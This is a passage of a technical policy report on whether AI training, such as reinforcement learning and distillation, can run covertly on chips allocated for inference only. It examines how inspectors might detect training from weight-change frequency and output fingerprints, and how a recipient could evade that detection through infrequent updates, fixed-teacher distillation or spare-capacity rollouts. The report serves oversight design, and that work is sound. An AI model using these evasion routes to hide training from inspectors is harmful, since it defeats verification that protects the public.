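If each training step takes 10 minutes and the trainer publishes new weights after every second step, a 5-minute delivery leaves the workers 15 minutes out of every 20 to generate rollouts with the new weights. The pool of workers must then be a third larger than if delivery were instant. With a 15-minute delivery, it must be four times as large. More inference chips, which an inference-only allocation supplies, can therefore compensate for a slow link. Sending only the changed weights would reduce the amount of data transferred, and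 Song and colleagues list that as future work.

Zhang and colleagues tested their HeteroRL system, which uses GEPO, on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. One machine trained the model and four generated rollouts. They simulated delays of up to 1,800 seconds, drawn at random from distributions that resemble network delays.

| System | Largest model (parameters) | Machines | Link | Source |
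|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | Contributors' machines | Real, about 0.6 gigabits per second | Miahi and Belilovsky |
| AuroraRL | 14 billion | 6 H100s in the US, 12 A100s in Canada | Real, 0.5–1 gigabit per second | Ruan and colleagues |
| ECHO-2 | 32 billion | Data-center trainer, 76 remote gaming cards | Remote, with capped speeds | Song and colleagues |
| HeteroRL | 8 billion | 1 training node, 4 generating nodes | Simulated delay of up to 30 minutes | Zhang and colleagues |
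| Composer 2 | About 1 trillion | 3 or 4 clusters around the world | Real, speed not reported | Sequoia Capital |

### Where staleness begins to hurt

Song and colleagues varied the maximum staleness while keeping the other settings fixed. With limits of 3, 4 and 6 updates, the 8-billion-parameter model stayed within about 5 percent of the version trained without lag. With a limit of 11, training diverged. They cite a related analysis in which the largest safe step size shrinks roughly in proportion to staleness, so a developer might be able to tolerate more lag by taking smaller steps in training.

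Ruan and colleagues found losses at smaller lags. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with Prime Intellect's software and allowed a lag of one, two or four updates. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy was 90.4 percent with a lag of one, 88.8 with two and 89.0 with four. On a competition test with only 30 problems, the scores were 72.8, 67.4 and 63.0 percent. These differences are small, at most about eight problems on the first test and three on the second. They are weaker evidence than the divergence in ECHO-2, but still a reason not to treat six updates as a safe limit for every model and task.

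HeteroRL used much longer lags, of up to 64 updates. The scores below are averages over four mathematics tests for the 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 54.1 before training. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that uses one importance weight for a whole rollout.

| Method | No delay | Delayed, best score | Delayed, final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.8 | 56.6 | 55.8 |
| GSPO | 60.5 | 58.4 | 46.4 |
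| GEPO | 65.0 | 62.6 | 60.8 |

GEPO gained 10.9 points from training without delay, but with delay it gained 8.5 at its best and 6.7 by the end. Zhang and colleagues describe the loss from delay as only 3 percent, but it is larger as a share of what training added. With delay, GRPO kept only about a third of its gain even at its best, and GSPO ended up worse than the model it started from. Delay may not explain all of this, because only the delayed runs included a penalty for drifting from the starting model. GEPO's performance still dipped late in training, and Zhang and colleagues note that some runs collapse while others with identical delays don't.

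A working long-distance link causes far less than 64 updates of lag. In AuroraRL's runs with the 8-billion-parameter model, preparing and sending an update took 7 to 12 seconds, and a step took about a minute. Composer 2's updates usually arrived in under a minute, and its steps took at least five minutes. In both cases, distance added at most about a fifth of an update to the lag of one to four updates that Dong and colleagues measured without any distance. HeteroRL's conditions are closer to a long outage, or to a recipient that deliberately sends new weights rarely to avoid an inspector's attention.

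### Rollouts as a service

Developers can now get ready-made software for generating samples remotely. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system from Nvidia that runs rollouts as a web service. The trainer submits a task, and the service sets up a sandbox, runs the model through its tool calls, scores the result, and returns the tokens and the score. Any training software can use the service, because the two sides only exchange web requests. The Nvidia team used it to train models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on software engineering and other tasks. They separated the two sides so that engineers could change one without rebuilding the other, but the separation also makes it easier to put the two sides in different places.

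Commercial providers have built similar services for much larger models. Baseten's *Optimizing delta weight syncs for managed rollouts* describes a service in which customers keep the trainer and Baseten runs the rollouts on the same infrastructure that serves ordinary users. The trainer uploads each update to cloud storage, and the rollout clusters download it. In Baseten's example with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, only 0.09 percent of the weights had changed, so the update was 1.55 gibibytes (a unit slightly larger than a gigabyte) instead of 717. The new version began answering requests after an average of 36 seconds, and the clusters stopped taking requests for only six of those seconds.

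The free version from Hugging Face works on the same principle. In its demonstration, a trainer with one GPU, a rollout server and a server running the word game Wordle had no private network in common, and the trainer shared new weights through a storage folder. The models had only 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, so the demonstration provides little evidence of large-scale performance, but it does show that the basic setup no longer requires a specialist engineering team.

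### What remains unproven at frontier scale

Composer 2 is the strongest evidence that the method works for very large models. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model whose full weights take up about a terabyte. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* reports that the average update for a checkpoint of that size was 20.3 gibibytes, or 2 percent of the full model. Sending updates instead of full copies cut traffic by about 94 percent over 50 steps, even counting the occasional full copies sent as a safeguard. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Dzhulgakov says that swapping in new weights paused the workers for perhaps 30 seconds. Cassano adds that when demand was low, Cursor also generated training data on chips that otherwise served its previous model to users.

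On Cursor's own coding benchmark, the finished model scored 61 percent, up from 36 for Kimi K2.5. Part of that gain came from further pretraining on code, and Cursor hasn't published a matching run with all the chips in one place, so we can't tell whether the split reduced quality, or by how much. Dzhulgakov, whose company sells the service, makes an informed guess that asynchronous training might lose a few percent, which keeping all the chips busy more than makes up for. The controlled staleness experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Ruan and colleagues lacked the hardware to test AuroraRL on very large mixture-of-experts models.

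The remote share in a well-run frontier system is also uncertain. Cassano calls it a myth that reinforcement learning needs far more inference than training, and blames inefficient open-source software for the impression. With inference and training both fully optimized, Cassano expects rollouts to need only a third as many chips as training, in line with the $2N$ and $6N$ rules. If Cassano is right, a recipient with excellent software could move less of the work abroad than the Olmo 3 figures suggest, and would need a larger trainer at home.

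Long tasks may be a harder problem than long distances. With steps of 5 to 15 minutes, the 7,500-second straggler in Chen and colleagues' coding runs would last for 8 to 25 updates, and ECHO-2's training diverged at a staleness limit of 11. Workers can reduce the staleness by switching to newer weights partway through a rollout, so that only the early tokens come from the oldest weights. But as developers train agents on tasks that last for hours, they will face this much staleness even when the trainer and the workers are in the same building.

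## Would frequent weight updates reveal reinforcement learning on an inference cluster?

An inspector who can tell when the weights change would be able to detect an ordinary reinforcement-learning run, because its rollout workers load new weights every few minutes. Most commercial AI services keep the same weights for months, so frequent updates are good evidence of training, although a few honest companies change theirs several times a day. Unchanged weights are only weak evidence that nobody is training, because a recipient can also produce useful training data with a model that is never updated.

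### Why the workers need new weights

Jacob Jackson and two colleagues at Cursor explain the reason in their account of Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. As Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe it, the trainer has to work out which change in the weights $\theta$ would raise the average reward $J$. The policy gradient theorem gives the answer as an average over the model's own behavior:

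$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, such as the state of the user's code, $a$ is the model's action and $R$ is the reward. The formula holds only if the actions come from the current model, $\pi_\theta$. After an update, the stored samples come from an older model, so the trainer must either send out the new weights and collect new samples, or use importance weights to correct for the difference between the two models.

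In Chen and colleagues' coding run with Qwen3-235B Thinking, the workers delivered 1.95 samples per second and the trainer used 512 for each update, which implies new weights about every 4.4 minutes, or 330 times a day. Composer 2's steps of 5 to 15 minutes imply 96 to 288 updates a day. Workers don't always get new weights this quickly. Chen and colleagues accepted samples up to 16 updates old, which is about 70 minutes at the pace of the Qwen3 run, and in another experiment they sent new weights only after every fifth step.

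### What an inspector could observe

The most direct sign is a change in the weights. A program can reduce a model's weights to a hash, a short string that changes if any weight does. An inspector could log these hashes and count the versions without seeing the model, but would have to trust that the hashes were computed from the weights the chips are actually running.

Outputs offer a second way to check. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, along with the probabilities the model gave to the likeliest candidates. These numbers vary a little even when the weights stay the same, because the chips process each request alongside others. The method therefore repeats the request and compares averages from two periods:

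$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ is the average logarithm of token $i$'s probability in each period. To see whether $S$ is larger than chance would produce, the software pools the readings, splits them at random many times and recalculates it for each split. In tests on five models with up to 8 billion parameters, the method picked up changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year.

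The method works less well with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of an unchanged model. One step of adapter training moved the model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning. It also needs a service that reports probabilities. Only 23 percent of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so. (An endpoint is an address at which a provider serves a particular model.)

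A later method by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only the model's output text. It looks for prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied, so that a slight change in the weights alters which one is more likely. They found such prompts for 78 percent of the 131 commercial endpoints they tried. Neither method can distinguish a change in the weights from a change in the server's software or chips, because either can shift the outputs. An inspector who knows the declared model could go further by re-running a sample of requests on it.

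The remaining signs are circumstantial. Inbound transfers of similar size at regular intervals would be consistent with weight updates, as would brief pauses in generation while the workers load the new weights. Prompts may also arrive in groups of eight or more, because GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. In the interview published by Sequoia Capital, Dzhulgakov mentions groups as large as 128, whereas someone using a chatbot usually wants one answer. Checking for grouped prompts would wrongly flag some companies that are only testing a model, since they may also run each question many times. It would also miss companies that learn from live users, because they get only one attempt per prompt.

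### How often commercial services change

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 likely changes in a combined 42.8 years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, while Fireworks AI's endpoints averaged 2.2 each per year. Of the 37 likely changes, 34 affected open-weight models.

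The 2026 study followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. That is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, though with so few events the true rate could plausibly be from one to five. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the changes, when the company redirected users of a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

Developers also update their own chatbots at intervals of weeks or months. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reports an update to GPT-5.2 Instant on February 10, 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list another to GPT-5.5 Instant on May 28, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on July 9.

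Cursor is the exception. It trains its Tab model, which handles over 400 million requests a day, on whether users accept the model's suggestions. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor trains Composer in a similar way, and *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that a new version can be released as often as every five hours.

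| What is running | Time between new versions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, Qwen3-235B coding agent | About 4 minutes | Chen and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning, Composer 2 | 5–15 minutes | Sequoia Capital |
| Tab, learning from live users | 1.5–2 hours | Jackson and colleagues |
| Composer, learning from live users | 5 hours at the fastest | Jackson and colleagues |
| 53 commercial endpoints | About 5 months on average | Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 |
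| 189 commercial endpoints | About 14 months on average | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 |

Training updates weights more than 10,000 times as often as ordinary services do, leaving aside Cursor's live products. If 1,000 services changed independently at the 2025 rate, an inspector would see about one case a year of a service changing twice on the same day, or about eight at the 2026 rate. Real changes probably cluster more, since companies sometimes reverse a bad update. Even so, an alarm set at ten new versions a day would almost never go off for services like these.

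The two studies can't show how many services resemble Cursor's, because neither could count rapid changes well. The 2025 method compares one day's readings with the next day's and discounts endpoints that already fluctuate a lot. The 2026 study counted a change only if the old and new behavior each lasted at least four days. But some of the changes the studies counted may have been in software or hardware, so a typical service's weights may change even less often than the averages suggest.

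Nobody appears to have published measured error rates for a detector that counts updates. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports error rates for a different sign of training, the rhythm of training steps in a data center's electricity use. In simulations where the operator wasn't trying to hide the training, the method caught at least 96 percent of training runs and raised false alarms for 1 percent of inference workloads. If 10 of 1,000 clusters were training, that would mean about ten correct alarms and ten false ones, so an inspector would still have to investigate each case. The method also wouldn't detect a cluster that generates rollouts for a trainer in another country, because that cluster runs no training steps.

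### Honest services that would set off an alarm

To update Composer, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights and tests the result before releasing it. This is reinforcement learning, with customers' requests serving as the rollouts. An inspector who flagged it would be raising a false alarm only if the inference-only condition allows a company to learn from its own customers. If it does, any recipient with a popular product has a legitimate reason to update its weights several times a day, and frequent updates become much weaker evidence of a violation.

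The practice could spread. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, which would multiply the number of models updated this way. Cognition, another coding company, gave a small group of users early access to a model it was still training, according to Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*. Cassano says in the Sequoia Capital interview that Cursor is trying to shorten the interval between live updates but expects to lengthen it again as its agents take on longer tasks.

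An inspector who counts new weights across a whole cluster could mistake routine updates to customer-specific adapters for reinforcement learning. A host with 1,000 customers who each refresh an adapter once a month would load about 33 new ones a day, or one every 44 minutes, even though no single customer's model is changing quickly. The inspector would therefore need to track each customer's model separately, which requires a reliable record of which version replaced which.

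Hosts that offer many models load weights constantly, but they mostly reload the same ones. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Alibaba's model market, where 94 percent of the 779 models received 1.35 percent of the requests but occupied 17.7 percent of about 30,000 chips. The system lets up to seven models share a chip and can switch from one model to another partway through an answer. In a trial with tens of models, it cut the number of chips needed from 1,192 to 213. *Cross-Model Autoscaling for Shared LLM Serving* (2026) also relies on switching models within seconds to handle bursts of demand.

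If a provider banned frequent weight loading, a host like Alibaba could need 5.6 times as many chips for the same service, a severe loss for a recipient with a fixed allocation. Comparing fingerprints avoids most of this problem, because a host that switches models keeps returning to versions the inspector has already recorded, whereas a training run keeps producing new ones.

### Training that would not set it off

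A reinforcement-learning run can update its workers less often and train on older samples, though this makes training somewhat less reliable. A recipient can also generate synthetic data with a fixed model or distill from a fixed teacher, and neither requires updating the model that generates the text.

A fast, steady service doesn't rule out other work on the same chips. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, replayed a day of real requests and found that the chips used less than a fifth of their computing capacity on average. Their system fills the spare capacity with rollouts while still meeting the service's response-time targets.

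A single detection rate would mean little, because the rate depends on which methods recipients choose, and they would know the rule when choosing. An inspector who can read the fingerprints would catch nearly every run that updates its workers after each step, but would not catch any data generation from a fixed model.

### Alarms or registered weights

A provider could set an alarm for frequent updates and investigate when it goes off. This would place almost no burden on ordinary services, but the provider has to pick a threshold. An alarm set at ten new versions a day would flag Tab but miss Composer's live updates and any hidden run that updated at the same rate as Composer. An alarm set at one a day would flag both products. If an allocation hosted 20 products like these and five hidden runs with frequent updates, 20 of the 25 alarms would have an innocent explanation.

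The alternative is to let the chips run only weights that the recipient has registered in advance. The recipient submits a fingerprint of each version, and the inspector adds it to the list of weights the chips can load. A fingerprint doesn't show where a model came from, so the provider might also require an account of how the recipient made the model. Baker and colleagues list a similar condition among possible checks on inference, that any model used on a large scale has a declared training history. They also describe how inspectors could check claims about training by re-running randomly chosen parts of it.

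A register hinders reinforcement learning only if it limits how often the recipient can add versions. With automatic approval and no limit, a training run could register every update. If the limit were one new version per model per week, a trainer at Composer 2's pace would take between 672 and 2,016 steps between versions. The longest lag in the HeteroRL experiments was 64 updates, so a weekly limit would rule out reinforcement learning in anything like the form tested. It would still allow methods that learn in a few large rounds from a model that stays fixed between rounds.

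A weekly limit would barely affect most services, since they change only a few times a year. The exception is an urgent repair, such as when users find a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. Providers sometimes alter the model in response, and a slow approval process would leave the weakness open. The register would also need an entry for every format of a model, because each has a different fingerprint. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained in 16-bit precision but generated with 8-bit copies.

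Companies that learn from live users would lose the most. Even a one-day wait for approval would leave Composer's training data about five versions old, and Tab's at least 12. Jackson and colleagues say that the live signal is noisy even when the data is fresh, so Cursor might have to stop training on live use. In a trial with an earlier Composer, live training made the model's edits 2.28 percent more likely to stay in the user's code and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 percent. Tab gained more from the method, as the new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

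The better rule depends on who is using the allocation. A health ministry that runs a handful of models could register them in an afternoon and would lose little by waiting a week for each replacement. A commercial cloud with thousands of customer adapters would need automatic registration, a separate limit for each customer's model and a way to stop customers from registering the same model under many names. An alarm would take less work to run there but would catch less. Under either rule, a recipient could run an approved model continuously and keep all of its output.

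## Can the outputs of an unchanging model train another one?

A model whose weights never change can make another model much stronger. In January 2025, DeepSeek gave an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model most of the mathematical skill of its R1 reasoning model by training it on text that R1 had written. The student model must already be capable, and it learns some abilities much better than others.

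Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation from a fixed teacher doesn't need fresh samples. The student learns to predict the teacher's text just as a model in pretraining learns to predict human text, so the age of the text doesn't matter.

### From prompts to a trained student

The developer starts by collecting prompts, such as competition problems, programming exercises or questions generated by another model. They should be hard enough to need real reasoning, but not so hard that the teacher always fails. According to Patel and AJ, the problems in one stage of Qwen3's training could not have been used in an earlier stage, and they had to cover many subfields and be as hard as possible while remaining solvable for the model. Labs also hire people with science doctorates to write questions.

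The teacher then answers each prompt, usually several times. If the teacher solves a problem 30 percent of the time, eight attempts will include at least one right answer with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^8 \approx 0.94$$

In what developers call rejection sampling, a checker discards the wrong attempts. For mathematics it compares the answer with the known one, and for code it runs tests. If a question has no single right answer, another model can grade the attempt against a rubric, a list of what a good answer contains. Patel and AJ cite health questions, for which OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write rubrics. A checker that looks only at final answers will accept some attempts that reached the right answer by luck or faulty reasoning.

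Next, software removes exact duplicates by comparing hashes, and near-duplicates by counting the short runs of words two texts share. Without this step, the student would see some problems far more often than others and might memorize them. Careful developers also compare the prompts with the benchmarks they plan to use, since a student trained on the test questions gets a misleadingly high score.

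Everything up to this point is inference or ordinary data processing. Only the last step, supervised fine-tuning, computes gradients. The student minimizes

$$L = -\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the teacher's token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $p_S$ is the student's probability. This is the same loss as in pretraining.

### What the student can learn from

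Text shows the student only one choice at each position, even if the teacher was torn between several. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60 percent, "thus" 30 percent and "hence" 10 percent, and the software happens to pick "thus". A student learning from the text sees only "thus". A student learning from the full output probabilities sees all three numbers and trains to match them, by minimizing

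$$\sum_t \sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

Here $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary, and $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at position $t$. With enough samples, both methods push the student toward the same probabilities, but learning from the full list takes fewer samples and far more storage. R1 has a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens, so at two bytes each the full list fills roughly 260 kilobytes for every token of text. To save space, developers often keep only the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Learning from these probabilities also normally requires the student to have the same vocabulary as the teacher.

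A teacher model's text may include its reasoning trace. The answer to a hard problem can be a single number, which gives the student almost nothing to imitate. The trace adds thousands of tokens of intermediate steps, false starts and checks. Users can read the traces of open-weight reasoning models. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, OpenAI hid its traces by default, and Google showed Gemini's at first but soon stopped, probably for fear of distillation.

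The teacher can also give feedback on text the student has written. In on-policy distillation, this feedback is the teacher's own probabilities for that text. A teacher acting as a judge gives only a score for the whole attempt, and the student learns from the scores by reinforcement learning. A score carries very little information, but the student can do more than imitate the teacher, and recognizing a good answer is often easier than writing one. Patel and AJ point out that reasoning models make better judges because they follow a rubric more closely, so improving a teacher's reasoning also improves its judging.

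For 800,000 texts of 8,000 tokens each, the teacher's contribution would take up very different amounts of space:

| What the student learns from | What the teacher supplies | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's text, with its traces | One token at each position | 14 gigabytes |
| The teacher's full output probabilities | About 129,000 numbers at each position | 1.7 million gigabytes |
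| The teacher's probabilities for the student's text | One number at each position | 26 gigabytes |
| The teacher's judgments | One score for each text | 3 megabytes |

### R1's students and the thousand examples of s1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training set of about 800,000 samples. About 600,000 covered reasoning problems. DeepSeek sampled several attempts at each problem, kept the correct ones, and dropped traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. DeepSeek used the set to fine-tune six Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) notes that this was plain fine-tuning on the teacher model's text.

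The scores below are percentages. AIME is a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench of programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
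| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning instead | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

In the last row, DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter base with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 26 points lower on AIME than the distilled version. Reinforcement learning can still work at this size. Two months later, Alibaba's QwQ-32B scored 79.5 on the same test, mainly through reinforcement learning. But distillation let DeepSeek's student model skip the trial and error already done in training R1.

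Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* that 1,000 examples can be enough to improve a model's math performance. They collected 59,000 questions, dropped those that two Qwen models could already answer, and picked 1,000 spread across 50 subjects. A Gemini model wrote the reasoning traces. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven H100-hours. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent, and to 56.7 percent when software extended its reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.

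The model trained on all 59,000 examples took 394 H100-hours to train and solved one more of the 30 problems than the model trained on the 1,000 chosen examples. A model trained on 1,000 random examples solved four fewer than the one trained on the chosen 1,000. I wouldn't read much into a one-problem difference on a test this short. A thousand worked solutions can't have taught the model mathematics from scratch, so it must have known most of what it needed from pretraining and learned from the traces to reason at length before answering.

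### Choosing the teacher

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments on what makes a good set of traces. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the final dataset of 1.2 million examples scored 53 percent on AIME 2025, about 15 points more than DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. QwQ-32B's traces produced better students than R1's, although R1 was the stronger model on some of the target tests. Asking the teacher for 16 answers to each question helped, but filtering out wrong answers made no significant difference.

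Lambert similarly writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best models usually aren't the easiest teachers to fit into a training recipe. If so, a provider that allowed only weaker models on its chips would not necessarily prevent good distillation. Lambert also describes fine-tuning on a teacher's text as one of several stages. Labs generate and filter the data, fine-tune on it, and then do extensive reinforcement learning, so it is hard to say how much of the finished model's ability came from the teacher.

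Traces can be longer than necessary. Long traces take more compute to train on and tend to make student models verbose. In 2026, Griot, Scotti and Abraham had two teacher models, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B, write about 283,000 correct traces each, then used two other models to compress the traces to between 8.6 and 21 percent of their original length. Compressing traces moves some of the work from training to inference.

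### What the full trace adds

Companies that hide their models' reasoning traces often show users a summary instead. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, October 2026) includes an experiment on how much this protects them. 许 (2026) reports the scores in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, written for the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn. A student model trained on the full reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, compared with 71.8 percent when trained on summarized traces.

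The 8.6-point gap is 43 problems on a 500-problem test, more than luck would usually produce, although two training runs can also differ by chance. 许 doesn't give the student's size, its score before training or the number of traces. The starting score matters most, because a student that began at 40 percent learned a great deal from the summaries and somewhat more from the full traces, while one that began at 70 learned almost nothing from the summaries.

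OpenAI reported a similar test the next month in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, the student models worked on coding and defensive security tasks, and those given exact traces beat those given high-level summaries. The gap remained after a light round of reinforcement learning, but O’Shei gives no scores. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that further reinforcement learning can close gaps that developers measure straight after distillation, so the light round may have been too little to close this one.

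The wording of a trace matters as well as its length. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) told a model to rewrite a teacher's traces while keeping them coherent and preserving their correct answers. The rewritten traces were much worse for training students.

All these defenses depend on the teacher's owner controlling the model's outputs. A recipient that runs an open-weight model on the provider's chips can save the full trace, and the output probabilities too if it has enough storage.

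### Letting the student write

A student that has only read the teacher's text has never seen its own mistakes. When it goes wrong halfway through a problem, it is in a situation that the teacher rarely got into, and one error tends to lead to another. On-policy distillation addresses this by letting the student write and training it to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S} \sum_t \left[\log p_S(y_t) - \log p_T(y_t)\right]$$

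Training penalizes the student for each token it picks to which the teacher assigns a low probability. The student therefore gets feedback on which tokens were wrong, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it one score for thousands of tokens.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways to further train an 8-billion-parameter student that had reached 55.0 percent on AIME 2024 after training on text from teacher models. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800 GPU-hours. The 74.4 percent result includes the initial training on the teachers' text, although people sometimes quote it and the 55.0 percent as the results of two competing methods.

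Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) reported a similar result with another 8-billion-parameter Qwen student. The student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 60 to 70 percent in about 150 steps, and the lab estimated that reaching the same score by training on more of the teacher's text would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute. Lambert writes that by 2026 labs were relying more on versions with several teachers. Hugging Face also lists self-distillation, in which a model serves as its own teacher.

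In on-policy distillation, the teacher stays fixed while the student changes at every step. If the recipient ran the student on its own chips, the provider's chips would hold only the unchanging teacher, and an alarm for new weights would not go off. The teacher would only have to process the student's text, which is much faster than generating it. The recipient would therefore use little of its allocation, and its own chips would have to generate all the text. If the student generated its text on the provider's chips instead, those chips would again need frequent weight updates.

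### Synthetic text for pretraining

Models can also write text for pretraining, the earliest stage of training. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model whose developers generated about 400 billion tokens of synthetic data. Such data made up 40 percent of the tokens processed in pretraining. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o, the teacher for much of that data, by 56.1 to 50.6 percent on GPQA and by 80.4 to 74.6 percent on a mathematics benchmark.

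*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested mixtures of web and synthetic text by training more than 1,000 models. On the larger datasets, a mixture of one-third model-rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, and textbook-style synthetic text alone was worse on many subjects. Generators with more than about 8 billion parameters didn't reliably produce better data.

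Rephrasing can also help a model remember facts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) compared training ten times on the same passages with training once on each of ten rewritten versions. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, was 23.8 percent with repetition and 28.9 percent with rewriting. The rewriting model added no facts to the original passages.

### The cost of one reasoning corpus

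DeepSeek's 800,000 samples give a realistic size for a worked example. If each trace has 8,000 tokens, the corpus contains 6.4 billion tokens. R1 uses 37 billion active parameters for each token, so writing the corpus takes

$$2 \times (37 \times 10^9) \times (6.4 \times 10^9) \approx 5 \times 10^{20}$$

operations. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on it twice takes

$$2 \times 6 \times (32 \times 10^9) \times (6.4 \times 10^9) \approx 2.5 \times 10^{21}$$

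At 40 percent of an H100's peak speed, the training takes about 1,700 H100-hours. A cluster of 64 H100s could finish it in a little over a day.

Writing is less efficient per operation. In a 2025 overview of its inference system, DeepSeek reported that a server with eight H800s, the export version of the H100, wrote about 14,800 tokens per second. At that speed, writing the corpus takes about 960 chip-hours, not counting reading the prompts. If only one attempt in four passes the filters, it takes about 3,800 chip-hours, more than twice as many as training the student takes.

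The balance between the two kinds of work depends on the sizes of the models. In operations,

$$\frac{\text{writing}}{\text{learning}} = \frac{N_T}{3 E f N_S}$$

where $N_T$ and $N_S$ are the active parameters of teacher and student, $E$ is the number of passes over the data and $f$ is the fraction of the teacher's tokens that the developer keeps. With everything kept, the ratio in this example is 0.19. With one trace in four kept, it is 0.77, and for a 7-billion-parameter student it would be 3.5. A large teacher, strict filters and a small student all shift the work toward inference.

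Compressing the traces as Griot and colleagues did would reduce the student's training to roughly 150 to 360 H100-hours, but it would require more inference. Anthropic's result with summaries suggests that the student may not learn as well from compressed traces.

The student's training takes $2.5 \times 10^{21}$ operations, a quarter of the threshold at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring. The corpus is also much smaller than the campaigns that AI companies have alleged. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes one that involved over 13 million exchanges.

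But this total excludes the student's own pretraining. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which for the 32-billion-parameter version means about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, 1,400 times as many as the distillation. A recipient can skip that pretraining by starting from an open-weight model. If it had to pretrain its own, synthetic text would save it much less compute. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about $1.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations to generate a trillion tokens, but a 32-billion-parameter student needs $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ to train on them once, or about 135,000 H100-hours at the same 40 percent utilization.

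### What students fail to acquire

Early attempts at distillation copied the teacher's style better than its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. The models' answers sounded confident and well organized, and human raters thought they were about as good as ChatGPT's. But the models got facts wrong, and on tests of ability they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily.

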